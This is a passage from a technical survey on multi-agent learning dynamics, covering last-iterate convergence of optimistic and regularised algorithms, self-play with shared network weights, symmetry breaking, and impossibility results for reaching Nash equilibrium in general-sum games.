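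Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, credits the optimistic gradient method to Popov, who proved in 1980 that its last iterate converges to an equilibrium if the fixed step size is small enough. This result is global, meaning that it holds from any starting point, while local results hold only for runs that start close to an equilibrium. For matrix games, in which each player makes a single choice, Wei and colleagues later proved that the method converges at a linear rate, so the distance to the set of equilibria eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step.

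Convergence took longer to prove for optimistic multiplicative weights. Daskalakis and Panageas proved it in *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018), but only for games with a unique equilibrium and with exponentially small steps. Wei and colleagues proved a linear rate with ordinary step sizes, still assuming a unique equilibrium. Orabona removed that assumption in June 2026, though without a rate. The gradient method slows down only near an equilibrium, but multiplicative weights can also slow down because some probabilities are close to zero. Orabona found the lemma for this case with ChatGPT's help.

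### Why a long memory slows convergence

A linear convergence rate can be useless if its constant is bad. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 result by Yang Cai and others that, for any length of training, there is a game with two actions per player in which the last policy of optimistic multiplicative weights is still exploitable by a fixed amount. This is compatible with Orabona's theorem because the algorithm still converges in every game, although no single number of steps is enough for all of them.

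Multiplicative weights can respond slowly to a change in payoffs because it sets each action's probability from its total payoff over all past rounds. If heads has earned 50 points more than tails so far and $\eta=0.2$, tails has a probability of about 0.00005. If tails then becomes better by 0.1 points per round, it takes 500 rounds to return to 50%. Once gradient play has lowered the probability of tails to zero, its later updates don't depend on how badly tails did before. With the same step size, it raises the probability of tails by 0.01 per round and reaches 50% after 50 rounds.

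Lazarsfeld and colleagues showed that in games with a unique interior equilibrium, the number of steps needed grows like $e^{1/\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, and they proved that this dependence is unavoidable. Ignoring other constants, that is about 7 steps for a 50–50 equilibrium and about 22,000 for a 90–10 one. Optimistic gradient play avoids this problem, because Cai and colleagues report that its last-iterate exploitability falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$ whatever the payoffs. They also report that variants that pull towards a fixed anchor point reach $1/T$.

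Even when the last policy converges slowly, an earlier policy in the run may be hard to exploit. In games with two actions per player, Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that the best policy pair within $T$ steps has a combined gain from deviating of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Developers could save checkpoints and choose the least exploitable one, but that requires measuring exploitability, which is hard in large games. The same paper shows that in some games every policy in a long training run stays far from the equilibrium probabilities, so a policy can be hard to exploit without resembling the equilibrium.

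Another variant of multiplicative weights takes a very large trial step followed by a small real one. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, proved that it approaches an approximate equilibrium at a linear rate, and an exact one if the equilibrium is unique. The rate again depends on the game. They also proved that the algorithm is not a no-regret learner. It seems to be forgetful, but the evidence is only suggestive.

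### Playing the average on purpose

Cai and colleagues found a way to make the last iterate an average. Each player runs an ordinary learner privately and, in every round, plays the average of the strategies that learner has produced so far. The theorem about averages then applies to the policy each player uses.

The private learner needs the payoff each action would have earned against the opponent's private strategy. The player never sees that strategy but can calculate these payoffs because payoffs are linear. For example, if the opponent's average probability of heads was 0.6 after four rounds and 0.5 after five, the fifth private strategy must have played heads with probability $5\times0.5-4\times0.6=0.1$. The same subtraction works on the payoffs. With optimistic multiplicative weights as the private learner, exploitability is of order $\log d/T$ after every round $T$, where $d$ is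 the number of actions. The best earlier guarantees had the same dependence on $T$ but grew polynomially in $d$.

This is of limited help in deep learning because the players still have to average their strategies, which is hard with neural networks. The subtraction also magnifies errors. In round 1,000, an error of 0.001 in each of the two observed payoffs can become an error of about 2.

Players in real training observe sampled outcomes rather than exact expected payoffs. If they see only their own payoff, the guarantee of Cai and colleagues weakens to $T^{-1/5}$, so halving exploitability can take 32 times as many rounds. Zhang (2026) cites a later improvement to $T^{-1/4}$ in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*. Zhang also gives an algorithm with a rate of $\sqrt{d/T}$ if players see the opponent's action as well, as they can in self-play. No algorithm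 can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

The constants in Zhang's algorithm are huge, though. With ten actions and 90% confidence, its first phase lasts more than 40 million rounds and guarantees only that the upper bound on the players' combined gain from deviating falls from 2 to 1. The result is therefore useful for understanding how the difficulty scales, but not for deciding how long to train.

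### Regret matching

The last iterate of regret matching, the rule CFR uses to choose actions, can also fail to converge. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that CFR's last iterate diverges in rock-paper-scissors, and that a popular variant that resets negative regrets to zero fails to converge in a game with three actions per player, with or without optimistic predictions.

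Li and Huang studied a version that combines extragradient steps with a rule that keeps the overall size of the regret vector from shrinking. The step size is the inverse of that size. They proved that the regret vector's size always levels off at a finite limit, so the step size settles, and that the policies then converge to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game rather than drifting forever among several.

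That convergence result is global, but their linear rate is local. The linear rate requires a unique equilibrium and a limiting step size below a threshold that depends on the game. Li and Huang ran 216 random games, and all 184 in which they could determine the limit numerically met this condition.

Convergence can also depend on whether players update in turn or simultaneously. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule that adds half of the latest regret as a prediction of the next one. When players update in turn, their policies converge to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game, but in at least one game they remain exploitable forever if the players update simultaneously from the same starting point. Alternation doesn't guarantee convergence by itself, since in the $xy$ game it only stopped gradient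 play from spiralling out.

Nguyen and colleagues note that nobody has a general convergence proof for the alternating rule with a full prediction, even for its average policy. Still, that rule is the equilibrium solver in Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players do not see the whole board.

### Pulling the policy towards a reference

Regularisation stops the cycling by changing the game. Each player pays a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the uniform one. In the $xy$ game, a penalty of $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}x^2$ for player 1 and $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}y^2$ for player 2 acts like friction on the spring. The update becomes

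$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta\alpha)x_t+\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=(1-\eta\alpha)y_t-\eta x_t,$$

and each step multiplies the squared distance by $(1-\eta\alpha)^2+\eta^2$. With $\alpha=\eta=0.1$, this is 0.9901, the same as for extragradient.

Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds such a penalty into multiplicative weights. If $\pi_t$ is the current policy, $\rho$ the reference policy (the "magnet"), and $q_t(a)$ the expected payoff of action $a$ against the opponent's current policy, the update is

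$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\left[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary multiplicative weights, in which old payoffs never lose influence. With a positive $\alpha$, the outer exponent is below 1, so the penalty also makes the influence of old payoffs fade. For $\alpha=\eta=0.1$, a payoff loses half its weight after about 70 steps. In zero-sum matrix games, the last iterate converges at a linear rate from any interior starting point if the step size is small enough relative to $\alpha$.

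It converges to the wrong place, however. Setting $\pi_{t+1}=\pi_t=\pi$ and solving gives

$$\pi(a)\propto\rho(a)\,e^{q(a)/\alpha}.$$

In an interior Nash equilibrium, all actions earn the same payoff, so $e^{q(a)/\alpha}$ is the same for every action and the formula returns the reference policy $\rho$. An interior equilibrium can therefore be a fixed point only if $\rho$ was already that equilibrium. Otherwise the players reach the equilibrium of the regularised game.

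This bias does not show up in matching pennies because the equilibrium there is uniform. It does show up in Schmid's two-action game from the previous section, where both players should choose A two thirds of the time. With a uniform reference and $\alpha=1$, player 1 ends up choosing A 57% of the time and player 2 70%, with an exploitability of 0.19. With $\alpha=0.1$, the figures are 66% and 67%, and exploitability is 0.023.

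With a weaker penalty, training converges to a point closer to a Nash equilibrium, but more slowly. In the $xy$ game, the step size has to stay below about $2\alpha$, and the best choice shrinks the squared distance to equilibrium by only a fraction $\alpha^2$ per step. Making $\alpha$ ten times smaller therefore requires about 100 times as many steps. Developers can lower $\alpha$ gradually during training, but if the guarantee has to hold at every step, the convergence rate that Cai and colleagues cite for such a schedule is only about $T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is the number of steps.

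### Moving the reference

Perolat and colleagues keep the penalty at full strength and move the reference policy instead. Their method is called R-NaD, short for regularised Nash dynamics. It repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards. If player 1 takes action $a$ and player 2 takes action $b$, player 1's reward becomes
$$r_1-\alpha\ln\frac{\pi_1(a)}{\rho_1(a)}+\alpha\ln\frac{\pi_2(b)}{\rho_2(b)},$$
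and player 2's reward is the negative of this. Each player pays for departing from their own reference policy and receives what the opponent pays, so the game stays zero-sum.
2. Train on these rewards until the policies settle.
3. Make the resulting policies the new reference and start again.

If step 2 finds the exact regularised equilibrium every time, exploitability in Schmid's game with $\alpha=1$ and a uniform first reference is 0.19 after the first round, 0.07 after the second and 0.04 after the fourth, even though the penalty's weight stays the same. The formula for the fixed point explains this decline, because it implies that every round reduces the summed KL divergence from a Nash equilibrium by at least the divergence between the new policies and the old reference. Progress can stop only when the reference stops moving, and then the penalty is zero and the policies are in equilibrium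 in the original game.

According to Li and Huang, Perolat and colleagues proved that the policies converge at a linear rate to the equilibrium of each regularised game. They also proved that the policies converge to an equilibrium of the original game in the long run, but gave no rate. In deep learning, step 2 usually ends after a fixed number of updates, even if the policies have not settled, and the proof does not cover this.

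A related method uses the running average of the policy as the reference. In Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, each update first takes an optimistic multiplicative weights step to an intermediate policy $x_{t+1/2}$, then moves part of the way towards the average $\bar x_t$:

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,x_{t+1/2}+\beta\,\bar x_t.$$

Unlike a fixed magnet, the pull towards the average policy does not bias where training converges, because it disappears when the policy and its average coincide. Savcı proved that the last iterate converges if training starts close enough to an interior equilibrium and the steps are small. The proof also covers plain multiplicative weights as the first step, which would spiral outwards without the pull.

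Convergence from any starting point is only a conjecture, and only for small $\beta$. Savcı found that with a larger $\beta$ in larger games, the policy and its average can coincide too early and get stuck at an exploitability of around 0.1. Optimistic multiplicative weights without any pull solved the same games almost exactly. Even with a small $\beta$, the error in large games fell slowly, at a rate of about $t^{-1/3}$.

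Savcı's main argument for the running average is that, with neural networks, an outdated reference can pull the policy back to something exploitable. If R-NaD resets its reference every 200 updates, the reference is 100 updates old on average but 200 at worst, while a running average can keep a steady lag of 100. With these settings, 10 of 40 R-NaD runs collapsed, compared with none of the 40 runs of GARIP, which uses the running average. Savcı proves that a steady lag has the lowest peak for a given average, but this only restates that a maximum can't be below the mean. The argument depends on experiments in a small set of games, which found that collapse follows the peak lag. Over the full range of settings, the two methods collapsed about equally often, and Savcı accepts that R-NaD could avoid the problem by resetting its reference every 100 updates.

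## What changes when all players share one set of weights?

The convergence results above allow the two players to hold different policies, but self-play systems often train a single network and use it for every player. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, call this standard for teams of identical agents because it needs less data and simpler infrastructure. If the network's input doesn't reveal which player it is controlling, two players who observe the same thing draw their actions from the same distribution. Training can then reach only symmetric profiles, meaning sets of strategies in which players in the same position all use the same one.

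### An equilibrium in identical strategies always exists

Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium, meaning one that stays the same under any relabelling of players and actions that preserves the payoffs. In the symmetric equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, for example, both players play each action with probability one third.

The proof uses a rule for revising strategies. For each player $i$ and action $a$, let $g_i(a)$ be what the player would gain by switching to $a$, or zero if switching wouldn't help. The rule replaces the probability $s_i(a)$ with

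$$s_i'(a)=\frac{s_i(a)+g_i(a)}{1+\sum_b g_i(b)}.$$

Nash's existence proof uses a rule that shifts each player's strategy toward actions that would earn more against the other players' current strategies. The rule leaves the strategies unchanged exactly when no player can gain by switching, which means they form an equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule mapping a closed, bounded, convex set into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Nash's rule ignores the names of players and actions, so it maps symmetric profiles to symmetric profiles. These profiles form a convex set because the average of two symmetric profiles is symmetric, so applying Brouwer's theorem to that set gives a symmetric equilibrium. The proof doesn't show that training will find this equilibrium or that its payoff is good.

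Chess is not symmetric between its players, because White moves first. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020) handles this with a symmetric higher-level game, in which two people each submit one chess algorithm and a coin toss then decides who plays White. The network still needs its colour as an input.

### Zero-sum games lose nothing

In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, players that share weights can still play an equilibrium. If $(x,y)$ is an equilibrium, swapping the players shows that $(y,x)$ is one too. Equilibria in these games are interchangeable, so $(x,x)$ is also an equilibrium. Any equilibrium strategy is therefore in equilibrium with a copy of itself, and it guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.

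*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium that respects all the symmetries of a two-player zero-sum game without having to identify them. But self-play can still cycle when players share weights, as it did in the 300-step run on rock-paper-scissors, which used a single policy for both players.

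### When identical players need to differ

Suppose two players each pick A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. If both follow a shared policy that picks A with probability $p$, they succeed with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/2. If one player always picks A and the other always picks B, they succeed every time.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the XOR game, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They use the same calculation to prove that a shared policy can't learn optimal play. Yet the best shared policy, tossing a coin, is a Nash equilibrium, as it was in the driving game.

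Suppose two players share a network and must choose different actions from a list of two. If the network always takes its most probable action, both players choose the same one and fail every time. Patil and colleagues found that several standard algorithms succeeded half the time when they sampled actions and never when they took the most probable one. If $n$ players must all choose different actions from a list of $n$, the best shared policy succeeds with probability $n!/n^n$, which falls from 50% for two players to 22% for three and under 4% for five.

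Hawk-Dove has the same structure, but with a conflict of interest. Two players compete for a prize, and each can fight or yield. Tewolde and colleagues analyse a version of it under the name Chicken, with these payoffs for the player choosing the row:

| | Yield | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0 | −1 |
| **Fight** | 1 | −10 |

In the two asymmetric equilibria, one player fights and earns 1 while the other yields and earns −1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player yields with probability 0.9. Yielding then earns −0.1 on average, and so does fighting, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. (Tewolde and colleagues print 0.1, which looks like a dropped minus sign.) The asymmetric equilibria average 0 per player, so each player averages 0.1 less in the symmetric one, entirely because both fight in 1% of encounters. The symmetric equilibrium may still be the better choice, because players who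 look for an asymmetric equilibrium separately may each settle on the one they prefer, and then both fight and get −10.

### Local optima in teams

In the A/B game, the best shared policy was a Nash equilibrium. The same is true in every common-payoff game, where all players always receive the same payoff. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved that even a local optimum, a symmetric profile that no small symmetric change improves, is a Nash equilibrium in these games. No single player can gain by deviating from it, even by a large change of strategy.

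The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one of $n$ interchangeable players could raise the team's payoff by $\delta$ if it switched to action $a$. Let each of the $n$ players switch to $a$ with a small probability $\epsilon$. The chance that exactly one of them switches is about $n\epsilon$, and the chance that two or more do is only of order $\epsilon^2$. The team's payoff therefore changes by about $n\epsilon\delta$, plus a term of order $\epsilon^2$ that might be negative but becomes negligible as $\epsilon$ shrinks. A small symmetric change would have improved the payoff, so the profile wasn't a local optimum.

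If training with shared weights reaches a local optimum of a team game, it has reached a Nash equilibrium. This is useful because gradient methods search locally. The result also holds approximately if players' payoffs differ slightly or training stops a little short of the optimum. But the proof requires that players can move a small amount of probability onto any single action. Some policies can't do this, such as those that draw a continuous action from a bell curve. With a real network, it may also be impossible to check how close training came to a local optimum.

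The equilibrium can still be fragile. In the A/B game, let player 1 choose A with probability $\tfrac12+a$ and player 2 with probability $\tfrac12+b$. They succeed with probability

$$\tfrac12-2ab.$$

With shared weights, $a=b$, and the best choice is 0.5. If only one player moves away from 50–50, the success rate stays at 50%, so a developer who retrains one player will find no improvement. Retraining both would help if they moved in opposite directions, since at 60% and 40% they succeed 52% of the time. Once one player drifts off 50–50, one action becomes strictly better for the other.

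Emmons and colleagues proved that this is typical. Except in a class of degenerate games, where randomising makes no real difference, a symmetric local optimum remains a local optimum when players may use different strategies if and only if no player randomises. They then searched for the best symmetric profile in randomly generated common-payoff games with two to five players and two to five actions. Depending on the size of the game, the best profile involved randomising, and was therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of cases. In coordination games, where the highest payoffs require everyone to choose the same action, the best profile was always stable.

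A stable symmetric optimum need not be the best profile overall. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. Robots with a shared policy could try for the larger reward by choosing b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise, but they would get it only 39% of the time. They do better if they all choose a, and no small change to their policies, shared or separate, improves on that.

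### Whose payoff the gradient follows

When players share weights, a developer can compute the gradient in two ways, which can lead to different policies. Let $u(x,y)$ be the payoff in a symmetric game to a player who uses $x$ against $y$. In ordinary self-play, the developer freezes a copy of the current policy as the opponent and computes how changing $x$ alone would affect $u(x,y)$. The developer can instead differentiate $u(x,x)$, so that the opponent changes along with the learner. The goal is then to find the policy that would do best if everyone adopted it.

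In Hawk-Dove, let $p$ be the probability of yielding. Against a frozen copy, the slope of a player's payoff is $9-10p$. This is positive below 0.9 and negative above it, so small steps lead to the symmetric equilibrium. If both players change together, the payoff is

$$u(p,p)=-10(1-p)^2,$$

which is highest when both always yield. Each then earns 0 instead of −0.1, but either could earn 1 by fighting, so this is not a Nash equilibrium.

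In a symmetric zero-sum game, a policy's average payoff against itself is always 0, so differentiating through both players gives a gradient of 0 everywhere and the network learns nothing. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) proves this for games with many steps. It also proves that in any symmetric game, differentiating through both players is equivalent to self-play in which the players pool their rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate but each gains by defecting, pooling leads to constant cooperation. Aghajohari and colleagues add such an update to their training to get agents to cooperate with copies of themselves.

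Ordinary self-play and the pooled version look similar in code. Policy gradient training makes actions more likely in proportion to the payoff that followed them. Ordinary self-play weights each player's actions by that player's own payoff, while the pooled version weights both players' actions by player 1's payoff. A related mistake is possible with language models. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies a training method that scores each answer relative to its group's average. If the same answer goes into the group twice, once for each role in a zero-sum game, its two scores cancel and the game provides no learning signal.

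The distinction doesn't matter in symmetric common-payoff games, where $u(x,y)=u(y,x)$ and differentiating through both players only doubles the gradient. With more than two players, developers can still update one at a time. The self-play algorithm in *Securing Equal Share* (2024) samples every other player's action from the previous policy, then updates the policy for one player only. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) extends simultaneous gradient ascent, in which each player's gradient is computed with the others held fixed, to a single network that maps each player to a strategy. In experiments, the method approached Nash equilibria even in games with infinitely many players.

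### Breaking the symmetry

The simplest remedy is to add a role label, such as "player 1" or "player 2", to the network's input. The shared network can then learn "player 1 picks A, player 2 picks B". Fu and colleagues tested this in a small game where two agents must cross a one-lane bridge in opposite directions, so one has to wait. A shared network reached the optimal score of −0.48 with a label, compared with −0.64 without one. Labels also helped in most of their StarCraft battles. With five units against six, for example, the win rate rose from 35% to 89%. It is unclear how much of that gain came from breaking symmetry, because units in a battle already see different things.

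Each agent must be given a unique label at deployment. Labels can also be hard to learn from. *HyperMARL* (2024) attributes failures of this approach to interference, in which updates that help one agent undo what another has learned. It reports that the problem is worse when the network processes the label together with the observation. To address this, it uses a second network to generate weights for each agent, which worked with up to 30 agents.

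Random numbers can replace labels, but only if each player draws its own and the players see each other's draws. A player who tosses a coin in private is playing a mixed strategy, and a single toss that both players see gives them the same input again. Patil and colleagues had each agent draw a random number and broadcast it, which ranks the agents. Each agent then ignores those ranked below it, so identical networks process different information. This solved the A/B game every time, and also solved the version with three players and three actions. Ordinary random noise inside the network left the success rate at one half.

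If two players each broadcast $k$ random bits, they can tell themselves apart with probability $1-2^{-k}$. One bit works half the time, which is no better than tossing coins, but ten bits work 99.9% of the time. The method assumes that every agent can broadcast to the others before anyone acts. It can also be hard to train, because random play with many agents almost never succeeds. Training did not converge with five players.

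If the same players meet repeatedly, they can use their history to act differently. In the A/B game, each player can choose by coin toss until their choices differ, then keep repeating its own last choice. They fail once on average, then succeed in every later round. Both follow the same strategy, but one remembers picking A and the other remembers picking B. Tewolde and colleagues describe a similar strategy for a game in which players have to match. That strategy requires players to remember the last round, see what their partner did, and keep the same partner.

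Moving in turn also works, since the second player can see the first one's choice and pick the other option. Fu and colleagues trained a policy this way on the version with four players and four actions, and it learned all 24 solutions, whereas separately parameterised policies learned only one. But the players must see or communicate each move, which takes longer as the team grows, and they must already agree on who goes first. Patil and colleagues point out that identical agents have the same difficulty agreeing on an order as they had choosing different actions.

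Developers can also give every player a separate network. Fu and colleagues proved that policy gradient training can then learn optimal play in the A/B game, because small differences between the players tend to grow. This solution works only if the networks stay together after training. If a developer releases only the network that always picks A, two copies of it will always fail when paired. Separate networks also did badly in some large StarCraft battles, winning 13% of games on one map where shared networks won over 90% with or without labels.

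Sometimes the environment breaks the symmetry by itself. In a food-gathering task where food reappeared at random places, Patil and colleagues' network did about as well without the random ranking, because the agents' surroundings already differed.

Copies of one language model can have trouble taking different roles when they work together. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that two copies tend to settle on the same action, which helps in games that reward matching but hurts in games that require different actions. Neither copy can work out which role to take just from knowing that its partner is a copy. Trying to predict the partner doesn't help either. *Theory of Scene* (2026) found that a model predicting its own copy runs into the same ambiguity it faced itself. The paper proposes having agents divide the work according to differences in the scene, which only works if the scene contains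 such differences.

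## Does self-play reach Nash equilibrium when interests are not opposed?

In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies under fictitious play converge to equilibrium even when their actions keep cycling. In general-sum games, the averages can cycle too, as Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 with a game that has three actions per player. *On Learning Algorithms for Nash Equilibria* (Daskalakis, Frongillo and colleagues, 2010) uses a version that works like rock-paper-scissors, except that the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1, and both get 0 for a tie. The only equilibrium is still for both players to choose uniformly at random, which earns each of them 1 on average.

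Suppose the players start with rock against paper and keep their current action whenever two actions look equally good. Fictitious play then goes like this:

| Rounds | Player 1 | Player 2 | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | 1 |
| 2–4 | scissors | paper | 3 |
| 5–13 | scissors | rock | 9 |
| 14–37 | paper | rock | 24 |
| 38–100 | paper | scissors | 63 |
| 101–262 | rock | scissors | 162 |

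The players then return to rock against paper, this time for 414 rounds. Each run ends when the losing player switches, and each is about 2.5 times as long as the one before, so the players' average play never settles. After 262 rounds, player 2 has played scissors 86% of the time, compared with a third in equilibrium. The players still earn at least the equilibrium average, because they never tie and even the loser earns 1 in every round.

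Daskalakis, Frongillo and colleagues proved that multiplicative weights fails in this game as well. Every step increases the mismatch between the two players' strategies, and their time averages move away from equilibrium, even if the players see the exact expected payoff of every action. The exception is when both players start with the same strategy and use the same step size. Then even their current strategies converge quickly. Self-play with one shared policy meets this condition automatically, so whether the players share weights can determine whether training converges.

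### What no-regret learners reach instead

No-regret learning still guarantees something in general-sum games. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, describe it as a folk result that the frequencies of joint play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over combinations of actions such that no player would do better by committing in advance to one fixed action. For every player $i$ and every action $a_i'$,

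$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\,u_i(a)\;\ge\;\sum_a \sigma(a)\,u_i(a_i',a_{-i}),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions. If $\sigma$ is the record of past play, the right-hand side minus the left is player $i$'s average regret for not having always played $a_i'$. Zero regret for everyone is therefore the same condition.

A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to randomise independently. Suppose the players in the Hawk-Dove game from the previous section alternate between "player 1 fights, player 2 yields" and the reverse. Each averages 0. Always yielding would have earned −0.5 and always fighting −4.5, so neither player has any regret, and the record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But each player's average strategy is to fight half the time. Two agents that play these averages independently both fight in a quarter of games and earn −2.5 each on average. Either could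 raise its payoff to −0.5 by always yielding, so the averages are not a Nash equilibrium.

In a two-player zero-sum game this can't happen, because the players' payoffs cancel in the sum of their regrets. Adding a third player can remove this guarantee, even if all payoffs still sum to zero. If Shapley's game gains a bystander who makes no choices and pays out whatever the other two earn, it becomes zero-sum, but the two active players face the same payoffs as before and cycle in the same way. The two-player theorems therefore don't cover poker with more than two players.

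### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) showed that a large class of learning rules, called uncoupled rules, cannot guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Fictitious play, gradient play and multiplicative weights are all uncoupled.

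One proof that uncoupled learning rules can fail to reach Nash equilibrium uses a game with three players, each with two actions. Player 1 gains by choosing differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays 50–50. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, player 1 has to play 51–49 in equilibrium to keep player 3 indifferent, while players 2 and 3 stay at 50–50. A convergent rule must leave player 1 at 51–49 in this new game. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1 there in the first game, where 51–49 is not player 1's equilibrium strategy.

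The same argument applies to every small deviation and to all three players, so no player corrects its own deviations. The matrix that describes how small deviations evolve therefore has a zero diagonal, so its eigenvalues (the growth rates of deviations) sum to zero. This means they cannot all have negative real parts, which Hart and Mas-Colell's definition of convergence requires.

The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that react only to current strategies. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that players who experiment randomly need to remember only the last two rounds to reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1, if one exists. The theorem also doesn't apply to two-player zero-sum games, because players who know their own payoffs also know their opponent's. Developers who run self-play usually know everyone's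 payoffs too, so they could use a coupled rule, but the standard algorithms are uncoupled.

In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption of uncoupledness. They used a game with three actions per player whose equilibria form a closed loop, and showed that no continuous, deterministic rule can move players steadily into the loop from every starting point. "Steadily" means that some quantity must fall whenever the players are out of equilibrium, and must take the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another. The rule must also leave players where they are once they reach an equilibrium. Such a rule would continuously shrink the whole space of strategies to a thin ring around the loop, which is impossible because the ring has a hole and the space does not.

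Games with loops of equilibria are rare, and Milionis and colleagues proved that convergent rules exist for almost all other games. One trivial rule is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. They extended the impossibility result to approximate equilibria in a range of games that are not rare, but only by assuming that players stop at every approximate equilibrium. The theorem does not cover random rules. Even players who jump to random strategies eventually land near an equilibrium, although this takes exponentially long.

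The trivial rule requires finding an equilibrium first, which is hard. In two-player general-sum games, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and so is finding a good approximation. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but no known efficient algorithm, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently, no training method, coupled or random, can reach equilibrium efficiently in every game. This is a worst-case result, so training could still converge quickly in a particular game, or slowly in all of them.

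Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, conjecture that if some rule converged, however slowly, in all games without such coincidences, and each of its steps were easy to compute, then every problem in PPAD would have an efficient algorithm. They prove this for the trivial rule. They also show that the usual style of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and queries it, is unlikely to settle the general conjecture.

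### Policy gradients that avoid the equilibrium

The impossibility theorems are compatible with failures being rare in practice. In *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) looked for failures in one of the simplest settings with continuous actions. Several players steer a shared system, whose next state is a linear function of its current state and their control inputs. Each player tries to minimize a quadratic function of the state and its own input, which it chooses by multiplying the state by a learned matrix.

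In these games, policy gradient can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, but it may not converge at all. Some equilibria are saddle points, which attract the players' policies along some directions and repel them along others. The starting points that lead to a saddle point have zero total volume, so training that starts at a random point near one has probability 0 of reaching it.

Mazumdar and colleagues sampled 1,000 random two-player games for each of many parameter settings. Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium of this kind. In two of these games, they started both players close to the equilibrium, and the policies moved away and settled into a cycle. Smaller steps would not prevent this, and the time-averaged policies did not reach the equilibrium either. In zero-sum versions of these games, policy gradient always converges if it starts close enough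 to an equilibrium.

Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, showed that gradient learning in general continuous games can also settle at a point that is not an equilibrium, where some player could still gain by slightly changing its strategy.

### Games with enough structure

Convergence is easier to guarantee in potential games. These games have a function, called the potential, that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. Common-payoff games are the simplest case, because the shared payoff is the potential. If players take turns switching to better pure strategies, every switch raises the potential, so no combination of strategies can repeat. A finite game has finitely many combinations of pure strategies, so the process must end at a pure equilibrium.

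The result depends on whether players update in turn or simultaneously. In the driving game, if one driver keeps left and the other keeps right, and both switch at once to match each other, they mismatch again. This can repeat forever. Simultaneous fictitious play can cycle in the same way. The drivers' average strategies then converge to the coin-toss equilibrium, which has an expected payoff of −4.5, but the drivers get −10 in every round.

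Markov potential games extend the idea to games with states. When a player changes its whole policy, the potential must track the change in that player's total reward. A game can fail this condition even if every state is a potential game by itself, because actions also affect which states come next. When the condition holds, independent policy gradient amounts to gradient ascent on the potential, and with small enough steps it doesn't cycle. If the policies are tables and play keeps reaching every state, the points where it stops are Nash equilibria, though possibly poor ones.

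The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games extends to zero-sum polymatrix games with any number of players. In these games, each pair of players plays a two-player game, each player uses the same strategy against all opponents, and all the players' payoffs sum to zero. A player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each pairwise game, so the average payoff from a fixed strategy depends only on each opponent's average strategy. The payoffs cancel when all the players' regrets are added, as they do with two players, and the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. The extended Shapley game is not polymatrix, because the bystander's payment depends on the combination of the other two players' actions.

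### Algorithms that aim for equilibrium

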